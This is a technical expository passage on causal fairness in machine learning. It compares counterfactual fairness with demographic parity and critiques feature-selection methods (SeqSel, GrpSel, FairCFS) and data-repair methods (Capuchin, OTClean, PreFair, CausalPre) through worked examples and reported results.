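Every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the hidden traits behind a fair prediction are independent of the sensitive attribute S. Changing a person's S doesn't change the distribution of their prediction, and the hidden traits have the same distribution in every group, so averaging over each group gives the same distribution of predictions.

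The second step is that a trivial modification can make any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. The modification is to use the prediction itself as the estimate of a hidden trait. Under demographic parity, the prediction is independent of the protected attribute S, so the trait is too, and a predictor that outputs this trait doesn't change when S changes.

They also compared three methods based on those of Kusner and colleagues with two simple ones on the law school data. One of the simple methods takes each student's rank within their own race and sex, and gives them the predicted grade at the same rank in the whole population. The simple methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the method based on hidden knowledge and 0.881 for a model with no fairness constraint. The method based on residuals had a lower error than either simple method, 0.908,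 although the paper's abstract describes the simple methods as outperforming all three existing ones. That method failed their test of demographic parity, however, which suggests that its causal model was wrong.

The simple methods also keep students in the same order within each group, while the causal methods rearrange them. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more transparent.

Ricardo Silva, one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts the first step only in the basic case where S has no causes and the predictor uses only hidden traits that are independent of S. If S has causes, a counterfactually fair predictor can use them, and their values may differ between groups. For example, if income affects disability in the lender's records, predicting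 approval from income alone is counterfactually fair, but the average prediction is 43% for disabled applicants and 62% for the others.

Silva mainly objects to the second step, because calling a number a hidden trait doesn't make it a trait that the person would have kept if their sensitive attribute had been different. Silva also finds the unstable rankings unsurprising, since the methods use different information to predict a noisy outcome. Even rankings by true grades and by an ordinary regression agreed poorly.

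### A test with two variables

Suppose that we know only applicants' sex and their test scores. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 60 for men and 50 for women. Nothing causes sex. A college standardises each score within the applicant's own sex:

Ŷ = (score − mean for own sex) / 10

It admits everyone with Ŷ above zero, which is half of each sex, so demographic parity holds.

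A woman who scored 60 has a Ŷ of 1 and gets in. To know whether the college treated her fairly, we need to know what she would have scored as a man. That depends on the correlation ρ between the scores that the same person would get as a woman and as a man. Nobody observes both scores, so even a randomised experiment couldn't reveal ρ.

| ρ | Her expected score as a man | Her chance of admission as a man | Applicants whose result would stay the same |
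|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 72% | 67% |
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 50 | 0% | 0% |

All four rows produce the same data, but the college is counterfactually fair only in the first. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction treats the standardised score as a trait that sex doesn't affect, which amounts to assuming the first row. That assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from demographic parity.

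Even in the first row, demographic parity isn't enough for counterfactual fairness. If the college admitted the top half of men and the bottom half of women, it would still admit half of each sex, but everyone would get a different result if they were the other sex. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a university meets its target by admitting only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

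I think Silva is right about the equivalence, although the second theorem shows something useful. Rosenblatt and Witter say explicitly that they can build a causal model of their choice, and they prove that for any predictor with demographic parity, someone can write down a causal model under which it is counterfactually fair. A regulator should therefore be wary of a company that supplies both the predictor and the causal model. However, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence as established.

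Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the Berkeley case, if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Under that assumption, auditors can use a failure of demographic parity to rule out counterfactual fairness, though parity alone would not establish it. The admissions gap between men and women across the six largest departments therefore rules out counterfactual fairness, at least if we count the influence of sex through choice of department as unfair.

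### When selection breaks the usual assumptions

The one-way test can also fail if sex affects who is in the records. Suppose half of men and half of women have an aptitude for law, and sex doesn't affect it. All the men apply to law school, but only 80% of the women with the aptitude and 20% of those without it do. Among applicants, 50% of men and 80% of women then have the aptitude. A predictor based on aptitude is counterfactually fair, but it violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. In a standard causal model fitted to the applicants, the gap would appear as an effect of sex, and removing this apparent effect would lower women's scores.

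*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* shows how general this problem is. Causal models in the fairness literature usually assume that S has no causes and that the hidden influences on different variables are independent. Together these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the men in the data had been born female, they would on average look like the women in the data. Randomisation achieves this in a drug trial. Ignorability may roughly hold for sex at birth in a whole population, but it usually fails if sex and other attributes both affect who enters the dataset.

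The paper derives a test that can reject ignorability for a particular dataset. Women are about half as likely as men to be in the Adult data. If ignorability held, every type of woman would be about half as likely to be included as if they had been men. Nobody's chance can exceed 100%, so no type of woman could have more than about a 48% chance of inclusion. But Adult includes every census respondent who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours, so some women were certain to be included. Ignorability therefore fails, and no standard model can capture the true counterfactuals for sex in Adult.

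A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to a standard model satisfies demographic parity in the data used to fit that model. If the model is wrong, the predictor may satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Under the paper's assumptions about the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity if and only if ignorability holds among the people in the data.

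The paper also argues that standard models can give disabled applicants too little credit. Someone who reaches law school despite a severe disability is probably exceptional, but the model's counterfactual for them resembles an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that if the disability can only lower scores, a counterfactually fair predictor can rate a disabled applicant at least as highly as another applicant with the same score. That seems correct, but it doesn't guarantee enough credit, because the model still doesn't account for how few disabled people reached the point of applying.

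### Newer results on when the measures agree

Demographic parity can match counterfactual fairness if we apply it within groups of similar people. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, assume that a hidden ability V is independent of S, that V and S together influence the features, and that we can work out V from the features and S. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to

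Ŷ ⊥ S | V

In their version, the counterfactual draws fresh luck for each person instead of keeping the luck they actually had.

On the law school data, enforcing ordinary demographic parity left 8.8% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness, while the proposed method left 0.9% with almost the same accuracy. But these figures depend on how ability is estimated. When a neural network estimated it instead of a causal model, the demographic parity method raised the measured unfairness to 16.6 times the original model's. An auditor using this condition therefore still needs a credible account of what ability is and how sex or race affects the features.

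The link with equalized odds can fail for image data. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of faces to change visible sex characteristics such as beards and jawlines, then trained a classifier for blond hair to give the same answer before and after the edit. The share of predictions that changed after the edit fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the equalized odds gap rose from 47 to 51 points.

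They attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with visible sex characteristics but not caused by them. Changing only the hair length flipped 20% of the new classifier's predictions, compared with 15% for the original. They trained a third classifier to rely less on such features. It reduced the equalized odds gap to 13 points, and changing the sex characteristics flipped only 4.4% of its predictions.

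As in the Berkeley graph, the result depends on what S stands for. If S stands for a whole upbringing, hair length is an effect of S, and a counterfactually fair classifier shouldn't respond to it.

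## Choosing features by conditional independence tests

A developer who has labelled the admissible attributes still has to decide which other features a model may use, such as the training course and hobbies in the hiring example. SeqSel, an algorithm by Galhotra and colleagues, selects them by running conditional independence tests on each feature, without learning a graph. It relies on faithfulness, but the developer doesn't have to label anything as inadmissible.

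### The two phases of SeqSel

The model may always use the admissible attributes A. SeqSel then sorts every other feature F, apart from S itself:

1. Keep F if it is independent of S given some subset of A. The subset can be empty.
2. If F fails, keep it anyway if it is independent of Y given A and all the features kept in phase 1.

Features that fail both phases are left out of the model.

In the hiring example, the training course passes phase 1 because it is unrelated to sex when nothing is held fixed. It would fail if SeqSel checked only with the test score held fixed, because the score is a collider. Hobbies fail phase 1 because sex influences them directly, and they fail phase 2 because they influenced past decisions. The model may therefore use the score and the course, the same features the path rule allows when the whole graph is known.

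Phase 1 is safe under faithfulness. If a directed path from S to F avoided every admissible attribute, no subset of A could block it, because a directed path has no colliders. F would then depend on S in every test. A feature that passes therefore has no such path, so a model that uses only A and such features satisfies the path rule.

Phase 2 is safe for the same reason that the condition on the labels is. Sex may influence the features that Phase 2 keeps, but an optimal classifier doesn't use them because they don't help to predict Y.

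Other classifiers may give weight to features that pass phase 2. Suppose that past employers hired 70% of applicants in the top third of test scores and 10% of everyone else, and paid no attention to hobbies. Football appears on the CVs of 80% of the top third and 20% of the others. Hobbies then pass phase 2. But a linear regression on football and the score band (1, 2 or 3) raises the predicted chance of being hired by 11 percentage points for anyone who lists football. A straight line can't fit the jump in hiring at the top band, and football partly makes up for this because it is more common there.

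Galhotra and colleagues found that several features kept in phase 2 contributed to their classifiers' predictions. They mention this as a practical advantage, but it means the guarantee for phase 2 didn't apply. A cautious developer could skip phase 2.

### Testing features in groups

GrpSel, from the same paper, tests many features at once. It first tests whether all the candidates together are independent of S given some subset of A. If they are, it keeps them all. Otherwise it splits them at random into two halves and tests each half, repeating this until every group either passes or is a single failing feature. Phase 2 works the same way, with Y in place of S.

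If a group is jointly independent of S, so is each of its members. This is true of any data, so with correct tests GrpSel never keeps a feature that SeqSel would drop. The converse, called composition, is that a group is independent of S if each of its members is. Composition holds under faithfulness but not in general.

In phase 1, the numbers of tests are roughly

SeqSel: 2^|A| × p

GrpSel: 2^|A| × k × log₂ p

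where |A| is the number of admissible attributes, p is the number of candidate features and k is the number of biased features, meaning those that fail. With 1,000 candidates, ten biased features and four admissible attributes, SeqSel needs up to 16,000 tests and GrpSel about 1,600. PC would need about half a million tests for its first round alone. The two formulas give the same number when k = p / log₂ p, or about 100 biased features.

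The formula for GrpSel is approximate because each group that fails leaves two more groups to test. With 1,024 candidates, ten biased features can require 151 group tests, compared with the 100 given by the formula. GrpSel and SeqSel need the same number of tests when about 128 features are biased. If every candidate is biased, GrpSel tests 2,047 groups, while SeqSel tests 1,024 features. GrpSel therefore never needs much more than twice as many tests as SeqSel.

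A group of safe features can also fail the independence test. Suppose the hiring records include an examiner's rating based only on the test score. The rating is independent of sex only when the score is held fixed, and the course is independent of sex only when the score is not held fixed. The two therefore fail when tested together, and GrpSel has to separate them even though both are safe.

The factor 2^|A| is the same for both algorithms. Ten admissible attributes would mean up to 1,024 tests for each feature or group.

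### Results on real and simulated data

Galhotra and colleagues ran both algorithms on four real datasets, analysing the medical records with one and then two admissible attributes. They also created extra features by combining existing ones. The last two columns show the conditional mutual information between S and the labels or predictions given A, which is zero if the two are independent given A.

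| Dataset | SeqSel tests | GrpSel tests | Labels | GrpSel predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, one admissible | 343 | 247 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Medical records, two admissible | 420 | 390 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| German credit | 525 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | 257 | 83 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Adult | 125 | 23 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

GrpSel needed 85% fewer tests on the German credit data but only 7% fewer on the medical records with two admissible attributes, presumably because many of the medical features failed the tests.

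Both algorithms finished within ten minutes on every dataset, so the savings made little practical difference. They would matter more with 1,000 features. The experiments used RCIT, a faster approximation of the kernel test KCI, and one test on Adult still took about eight seconds. At that speed, 16,000 tests would take a day and a half, and 1,600 would take three and a half hours. Larger groups needn't slow the tests much, since holding 256 attributes fixed instead of one added less than two seconds.

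The paper also compares SeqSel and GrpSel with Fair-PC, which learns a graph with PC and uses it to choose features. Fair-PC's classifiers were fairer than ones trained on every feature, but less fair and less accurate than those of SeqSel and GrpSel. Classifiers trained on repaired data were more accurate than Fair-PC's, but they too were less fair than those of SeqSel and GrpSel.

These fairness scores are weaker evidence than they appear. SeqSel searches for features that are independent of S given the admissible attributes, and the main score measures whether the predictions have the same independence. The earlier model that gave men a hidden bonus of half a point would get a perfect score on this measure. The other measure was the gap in error rates between groups, but a gap that comes from admissible attributes doesn't violate interventional fairness. On COMPAS, the researchers noticed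 that an admissible attribute related to race was affecting this second score.

Simulated data provide a better test because the true graph is known. On graphs with 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 nodes, the two algorithms found all the safe features except one.

Another simulation used only 1,000 records and up to 1,000 features. With 500 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about five that were independent of S. With 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47, while GrpSel wrongly dropped fewer than five. Doubling the number of features should only about double SeqSel's errors, so running more tests explains only part of the increase.

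This experiment counted only the safe features that the algorithms dropped, not the biased ones they kept, and group tests could easily lead them to keep more biased features. Suppose one feature in a group of 100 is related to sex, strongly enough that a test of that feature alone at a 1% threshold would detect the relationship 80% of the time. By a rough calculation, a standard linear test of the whole group at the same threshold would detect it only about 7% of the time. Whenever the test missed it, GrpSel would keep all 100 features. SeqSel can miss biased features too, because with four admissible attributes it keeps a feature as soon as any one of 16 tests fails to find a dependence.

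### Safe features behind a collider

Suppose that the hiring records also include a trainer's rating, which depends on both the test score and the training course and influences who gets hired. Sex affects the rating only through the score, so the rating is safe. But SeqSel drops it:

- With nothing held fixed, the rating is related to sex through the score.
- With the score held fixed, it is related to sex through the course, because the score is a collider.
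- It fails phase 2 because it influenced past decisions.

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which explains the one feature they missed in the simulated graphs. They suggest that finding such features requires data from interventions. In this example, however, another CI test would be enough, because the course has already passed phase 1 and the rating is independent of sex given both the score and the course. Also conditioning on features kept in phase 1 is safe under faithfulness, because any directed path from S to such a feature must already go through an admissible attribute. This doesn't work if nobody recorded the course.

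Dropping a safe feature makes the model less accurate but not less fair.

### Features that reveal sex only in combination

A more serious failure can occur when two features are harmless separately but not together. Let sex S and a feature X₁ be independent fair coins, and let X₂ be their exclusive-or, which equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. X₂ is then 1 for half of men and half of women, so X₁ and X₂ each pass phase 1. But the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ is S. If past employers favoured men, an optimal classifier would recover sex from the two features and reproduce the bias.

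GrpSel doesn't solve this problem. It tests X₁ and X₂ together, detects the dependence and splits the group. Each feature then passes when tested alone, so GrpSel keeps both. A developer could add a final test of all the kept features together. But this test can also fail when there is no leak, as with the training course and the examiner's rating, so the developer would need to investigate any failure.

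Faithfulness excludes this example because S has an arrow into X₂ but is independent of it. They are independent only because X₁ is 1 with probability exactly 0.5. If that probability were 0.55, the share of people with X₂ = 1 would differ by ten percentage points between men and women.

Exact cases should be rare in data that nobody designed. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful network faithful, and that a faithful network stays faithful under small enough changes. But near-cancellation is enough to mislead a test, as with the hidden bonus. If X₁ were 1 with probability 0.51, a test at the 1% threshold on 500 men and 500 women would detect the link between X₂ and sex only about 3% of the time. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies a stronger assumption that rules out such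 near-independence, and finds that this assumption can be quite restrictive even with three variables.

Some real data contain patterns like this. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) mentions currency-trading data with strong three-way interactions. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of a zip code, whose digits may reveal nothing about race separately but a lot together. Features that a developer creates by combining or masking other columns are also suspect.

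Having many weak proxies is probably a more common problem than an exclusive-or. Suppose 100 features are unrelated to one another, and each has a correlation of 0.05 with sex. Together they explain a quarter of the variance in sex. With 1,000 records and a 1% threshold, a test would detect each correlation only about 16% of the time, so SeqSel would keep around 84 of the features. Browsing histories may work like this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses them as an example of how a combination of features can reveal gender.

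One could test combinations of features instead of single ones, but the number of tests grows quickly. A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, which would require about eight million tests with four admissible attributes. Testing pairs would still miss any three features that reveal sex only in combination.

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for a variable's Markov boundary and tests for dependences that appear only when up to a chosen number of other variables are held fixed. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether the sum of three fair coins was odd or even, with 10% noise. With 100 records, the algorithm recovered every boundary perfectly when it could hold two extra variables fixed, while an older algorithm recovered almost nothing.

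The larger search also helped on some realistic networks but not on others. On the Alarm network, Lee and colleagues report an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best older method. The search took 18 seconds instead of 3. On Barley, whose variables have many possible values, the same setting, which holds two extra variables fixed, took 336 seconds and scored 0.31. Holding only one fixed raised the score to 0.52, because the larger tests had too little data.

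Another approach is to measure how much information a set of features carries jointly. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) scores subsets of features and separates the information a feature provides alone from the information that appears only in combination. A joint measure would detect the leak from X₁ and X₂, because together they carry one bit of information about S even though neither carries any alone.

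### Selecting features without admissible attributes

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Causal Feature Selection*, object that SeqSel can select different features depending on which attributes the user labels admissible. Their algorithm, FairCFS, needs no such labels. It finds the Markov boundaries of Y and S, and considers only the features in the boundary of Y. It keeps a feature if conditioning on some or all of the boundary of S makes it independent of S.

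This rule can keep unfair features. Suppose sex influences hobbies, hobbies influence which employees will recommend an applicant, and only these recommendations influence hiring. The boundary of sex then consists of hobbies. Recommendations are independent of sex given hobbies, so FairCFS keeps them, and sex influences the predictions of a model that uses them. In effect, the algorithm treats hobbies as admissible although nobody has labelled them admissible.

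The same paper reports a separate test of SeqSel, and the table shows some of the results with logistic regression. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions, in percentage points. The ordinary method selects features without regard to fairness.

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy, gap | SeqSel: accuracy, gap | FairCFS: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 72.7%, 10.8 | 69.8%, 7.2 | 69.8%, 1.2 |
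| COMPAS | 67.6%, 24.1 | 63.0%, 10.4 | 57.2%, 3.5 |
| Credit card clients | 80.6%, 2.6 | 77.9%, 0.0 | 77.9%, 0.0 |
| Students, mathematics | 91.9%, 13.0 | 82.1%, 9.5 | 91.9%, 13.6 |

SeqSel reduced the gap on all four datasets but lost up to ten points of accuracy. The remaining gaps aren't necessarily failures, because SeqSel allows differences that come from admissible attributes.

The zero gaps on the credit card data are also unimpressive, because about 77.9% of those clients didn't default, so both models probably predicted that nobody would. With a naive Bayes classifier on the same dataset, SeqSel's accuracy was only 29%, so that classifier was far from the optimal one that phase 2 requires.

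*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) presents an algorithm for selecting features that arrive over time and reports better fairness than SeqSel with comparable accuracy. But most of its results for SeqSel are identical to those of Ling and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence about SeqSel.

### When nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute

SeqSel has to test features against S, but an organisation might not record race or sex, sometimes for legal reasons. A common solution is to estimate the missing attribute from other features, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes in its survey. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that this doesn't guarantee fairness for the real groups.

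For example, suppose a lender serves four neighbourhoods of equal size, where 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of applicants belong to a minority. The lender assumes that everyone in the first two neighbourhoods belongs to the minority and nobody in the other two does. If it approves everyone in the first and third neighbourhoods, the approval rate is 50% for both estimated groups. But the true approval rates are 65% for the minority and 35% for everyone else.

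*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021), by the researchers who developed SeqSel, proposes using complaints instead. An auditor or customer flags decisions that look unfair, and the method assumes that all the flagged people belong to the same disadvantaged group. Suppose that race influences both neighbourhood and surname, but nobody recorded race. Neighbourhood and surname are related in the full data, and no recorded attribute explains why. Among the flagged people, who all have the same race, the relation disappears. This pattern identifies both attributes as proxies for race.

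Flagging can also create a relation between attributes. If the auditor looked at both surname and job title, the flag is a collider, so the two can become related among the flagged people. The method therefore tests every pair of attributes in both the full and the flagged data, then looks for a classification of the attributes that fits all the results. The method takes on the order of p² tests if the graph is sparse.

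On Adult and German credit, the method found 95% of the proxies in graphs from earlier research. On random graphs in which a fifth of the pairs were connected, it found all the proxies. When half or three quarters of the pairs were connected, it found 83% and left the most connected attributes undecided.

The researchers simulated the complaints by sampling fewer than 100 people from the disadvantaged group who had received negative decisions, but real complaints would also come from other people. They report that the method became reliable with more than 25 flagged records, which seems optimistic. With 25 records, a test at the 1% threshold would detect a correlation of 0.3 only about 13% of the time. Most correlations of that size would therefore seem to disappear among the flagged people, so the method could mistake ordinary attributes for proxies.

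Removing the proxies may not be enough. The paper defines them as the direct effects of the sensitive attribute, and proves that a prediction is fair if the proxies have no influence on it. But its experiments only remove the proxies from the inputs. In the earlier chain from sex to hobbies to recommendations, this would remove hobbies and keep recommendations, which sex still influences through hobbies.

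### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on feature selection has improved some of the tools but has not closed these gaps. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) chooses a set of features by estimating the conditional mutual information between the outcome and group membership given that set. But for choosing a model's inputs, this criterion has the same weakness as the condition on the labels, because it is met automatically if the features reveal the group exactly, as X₁ and X₂ do.

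*A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to balance accuracy against leakage through proxies. Its method isn't causal, and it leaves causal reasoning to future work. *Robust Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection With Correlated Structure Using Group Testing* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies group testing to very large sets of correlated variables, but not to fairness. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that little work combines fairness with variable selection in high-dimensional settings, where GrpSel should save the most tests.

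It also isn't clear how well the selected features keep a model fair when the population changes. In a simulation by Galhotra and colleagues, the sensitive attribute's influence on the outcome through certain attributes changed after training. The gap in error rates stayed at zero for SeqSel and GrpSel, but rose by up to 15 percentage points for methods that modify the training data. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* tested four other selection methods under a different change, where the outcome becomes more or less common, and none was robust. SeqSel's guarantee under faithfulness depends on the graph, so it can still hold if the arrows change in strength. But a new arrow from sex to a feature the model already uses could make the model unfair.

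## Changing the training data to remove unfair dependence

Data repair changes the training records so that sex and the inadmissible attributes no longer help to predict the label among people with the same admissible attributes. It keeps all the columns, whereas feature selection limits which ones a model can use. A reasonable classifier trained on the repaired data is justifiably fair.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Capuchin* for not simply dropping the inadmissible attributes. Dropping even one can make a model less accurate. Also, an organisation that releases data often has to include every column, so anybody could train a discriminatory model on the data. The second reason seems much stronger to me, since a good model gains nothing from inadmissible attributes after a successful repair.

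### Turning the condition into a database constraint

Capuchin, the repair system in that paper, uses a database constraint called a multivalued dependency. For hobbies I, decisions Y and test scores A, the constraint requires that if the table contains (i₁, y₁, a) and (i₂, y₂, a), it also contains (i₁, y₂, a). So among people with the same score, every hobby that occurs must occur with every decision that occurs.

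Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with a table of eight records. Here it is with hiring attributes in place of their letters:

| Hobby | Decision | Test score | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Hired | High | 3 |
| Football | Rejected | High | 2 |
| Chess | Hired | High | 2 |
| Chess | Rejected | Low | 1 |

The table violates the constraint because it has no rejected chess player with a high score. Adding one or deleting the hired chess players would satisfy the constraint. But independence depends on how often each combination occurs, which the constraint does not measure. Capuchin therefore numbers the copies of each record and treats the number as part of the hobby, so that "football 1" and "football 2" count as different values. If the constraint holds for the numbered records, the decision is independent of the hobby given the score.

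Capuchin then finds a repair by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy all of the hard clauses and as many of the soft ones as possible, by weight:

1. List every record that a repair might contain. These are the combinations of a hobby and a decision that both occur with the same score.
2. Give each one a variable that is true if the repaired table contains the record.
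3. Add hard clauses for the constraint. For example, if the table has a rejected footballer and a hired chess player with high scores, it must also have a rejected chess player with a high score.
4. Add a soft clause for keeping each existing record and for leaving out each new one.

In the paper's solution, Capuchin deletes one hired footballer and one hired chess player, and adds a rejected chess player with a high score. The employer then appears to have hired half of the high scorers with each hobby.

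Deleting the two rejected footballers would be a smaller repair, with two changes instead of three, and it would satisfy the constraint because every remaining high scorer got the job. But it would be a much worse repair, because a model trained on the resulting data would learn that a high score guarantees a job. The number of changed records is therefore a poor measure of how much information a repair destroys.

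### Repair by matrix factorisation

Capuchin's other methods use a table of counts for each value of the admissible attributes. For high scorers, the rows are (3, 2) for football and (2, 0) for chess. Hobby and decision are independent exactly when the table has rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of the same row.

Matrix factorisation looks for the rank-one table with the smallest squared difference from the original. A simpler method, independent coupling, replaces each count with

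row total × column total / group total

These are the expected counts from the G-test. The table compares the repairs for the seven high scorers. I calculated the factorised and coupled counts and the last column, which is for the transport method described below.

| | Original | Paper's MaxSAT repair | Fewest changes | Matrix factorisation | Independent coupling | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
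| Football, hired | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.57 | 3 |
| Football, rejected | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Chess, hired | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Chess, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Hiring rate, football | 60% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 71% | 71% |
| Hiring rate, chess | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 71% | 71% |

Independent coupling keeps the overall hiring rate of high scorers at five in seven and exactly preserves the relationships between sex, hobbies and test scores. Salimi and colleagues prove that the independence then also holds in new data with the same relationships. The MaxSAT and factorisation methods preserve these relationships only approximately, so their guarantee for new data is slightly weaker.

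Salimi and colleagues state that repairing data for even one independence condition is NP-hard because non-negative matrix factorisation is. That argument doesn't quite work, since the hardness result concerns factorisations of rank higher than one. Standard linear algebra quickly finds the rank-one table with the smallest squared difference from the original. However, minimising the number of changed records can be hard. If each combination occurs at most once and a repair can only delete records, the task is to find the largest rectangle of ones in a table of zeros and ones, which is known to be NP-hard.

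In practice, group size matters more. The number of hard clauses grows with the square of the number of candidate records in a group, so 1,000 candidates need about a million clauses. MaxSAT therefore works better with many small groups, and the other two methods work better with a few large ones. Since each group is a separate problem, a cluster of computers can repair the groups in parallel.

### Moving as little as possible

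*OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024) gives each change a penalty instead of counting the changed records. The user sets the penalty for turning one record into another, for example as the distance between their values. OTClean then looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that move the data to a distribution satisfying the condition. This is an optimal transport problem.

A fixed rule for changing records can't always make the smallest repair, because it changes identical records in the same way. In one example from the OTClean paper, the data contain two copies of a record, and the smallest repair changes only one of them. OTClean therefore assigns probabilities to changes, and here each copy has a 50% chance of changing. In the hiring table, changing each rejected footballer with a high score into a chess player with probability 0.4 would be enough to remove the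 unfair dependence. This alters 0.8 records on average and leaves every decision and test score unchanged.

Written as an optimisation problem, this has a linear cost but quadratic constraints, because independence involves products of probabilities. Such problems are NP-hard in general. The faster version of OTClean replaces the strict constraints with penalties and alternates between two steps:

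1. Hold the target distribution fixed and find a cheap plan for moving the data towards it. An extra term that favours spread-out plans allows the use of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix.
2. Hold the plan fixed and replace its result with a nearby distribution that satisfies the independence condition, using rank-one factorisation as in Capuchin.

Pirhadi and colleagues prove that this procedure converges, but the solution it reaches isn't necessarily the cheapest one overall.

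They enforce a different fairness condition from Capuchin's, changing the inadmissible attributes until I is independent of S given A and leaving the labels alone. A model can then use whatever the cleaned hobbies reveal about the job other than sex. But new applicants' hobbies still reveal sex, so their records need cleaning too. Cleaning requires each applicant's sex and changes hobbies at random, so two identical applicants could get different decisions. The condition also guarantees fairness only under faithfulness, which is doubtful here because the cleaning uses sex specifically to cancel out its influence.

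### Private synthetic data

An organisation may also want to release data without revealing anything about individuals. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the organisation publishes, usually by adding random noise. For example, the organisation can add noise to a few statistics and generate synthetic records from them.

*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) adds a fairness constraint to a system that connects attributes in a tree. The original system connects strongly related attributes, measures the joint distribution of each connected pair with noise, and samples the attributes one at a time along the tree. On the Adult data, it connected sex directly to income. PreFair allows only trees in which every path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible attribute, so it connected sex to income through education.

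Finding the best such tree is NP-hard even without privacy. Pujol and colleagues therefore offer a greedy algorithm, which always produces a fair tree but not necessarily the most accurate one. They also offer a slower algorithm that becomes optimal as the privacy requirement loosens. They say that the tree isn't a causal graph.

PrivCI, a newer method from Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026) in *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, checks the same path condition each time it adds a line. They argue that measuring a forbidden dependence and removing it later wastes part of the privacy budget, which limits how much information the system may reveal. Repairing the synthetic data afterwards also ignores errors the noise has already introduced. In their experiments, PrivCI's data were closer to the original than PreFair's and led to more accurate predictions.

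Both systems make income independent of sex given the admissible attributes, but a model trained on their synthetic data can still depend on sex when it is used on real people. Suppose the tree links sex to education, education to income, and income to relationship status, and only education is admissible. The model could learn that husbands earn more. The synthetic data can include women labelled as husbands, but real applicants who are husbands are men, so sex would influence the predictions through relationship status. Capuchin's condition avoids this because relationship status can't help to predict income once the admissible attributes are known.

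### How CausalPre rebuilds a dataset

CausalPre, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2025, has a target that is easy to write down. The user marks the sensitive, inadmissible and admissible attributes, and CausalPre treats the remaining features X as irrelevant to the sensitive attribute. It then aims for

P(s, i, a, x, y) = P(s, i, a, x) × P(y | a, x)

The first factor leaves the feature distribution unchanged. The second lets the label depend only on attributes not marked sensitive or inadmissible.

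Zheng and colleagues derive this from an imagined causal graph. If we knew the graph, we could delete the arrows from S and I into Y and keep all the others. The arrows among the features don't matter, because only their joint distribution enters the formula. We don't know which of the remaining attributes cause Y, so CausalPre allows all of them as causes. In theory, allowing extra causes can't move the target further from the original data.

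The full joint distribution has too many cells to estimate when there are many features, so CausalPre approximates it with overlapping groups of attributes. The paper shows how this works for six attributes:

1. Measure the mutual information between every two attributes, which is larger the more each reveals about the other.
2. Sort the attributes into groups that share a lot of information. Here these are {V₁, V₂}, {V₃, V₄} and {V₅, V₆}.
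3. Extend each group after the first with the attribute from another group that is most closely related to it. This gives {V₁, V₂}, {V₁, V₃, V₄} and {V₄, V₅, V₆}.
4. Multiply the distributions of the groups, conditioning on the shared attributes:

P(V₁, …, V₆) ≈ P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

If each attribute has ten values, the three groups have 2,100 cells in total instead of a million. But the approximation discards any relationship between V₂ and V₆ that doesn't run through V₁ and V₄. Choosing the best groups is NP-hard, so CausalPre uses a heuristic that starts the groups from weakly related attributes and repeatedly assigns the attribute that fits best.

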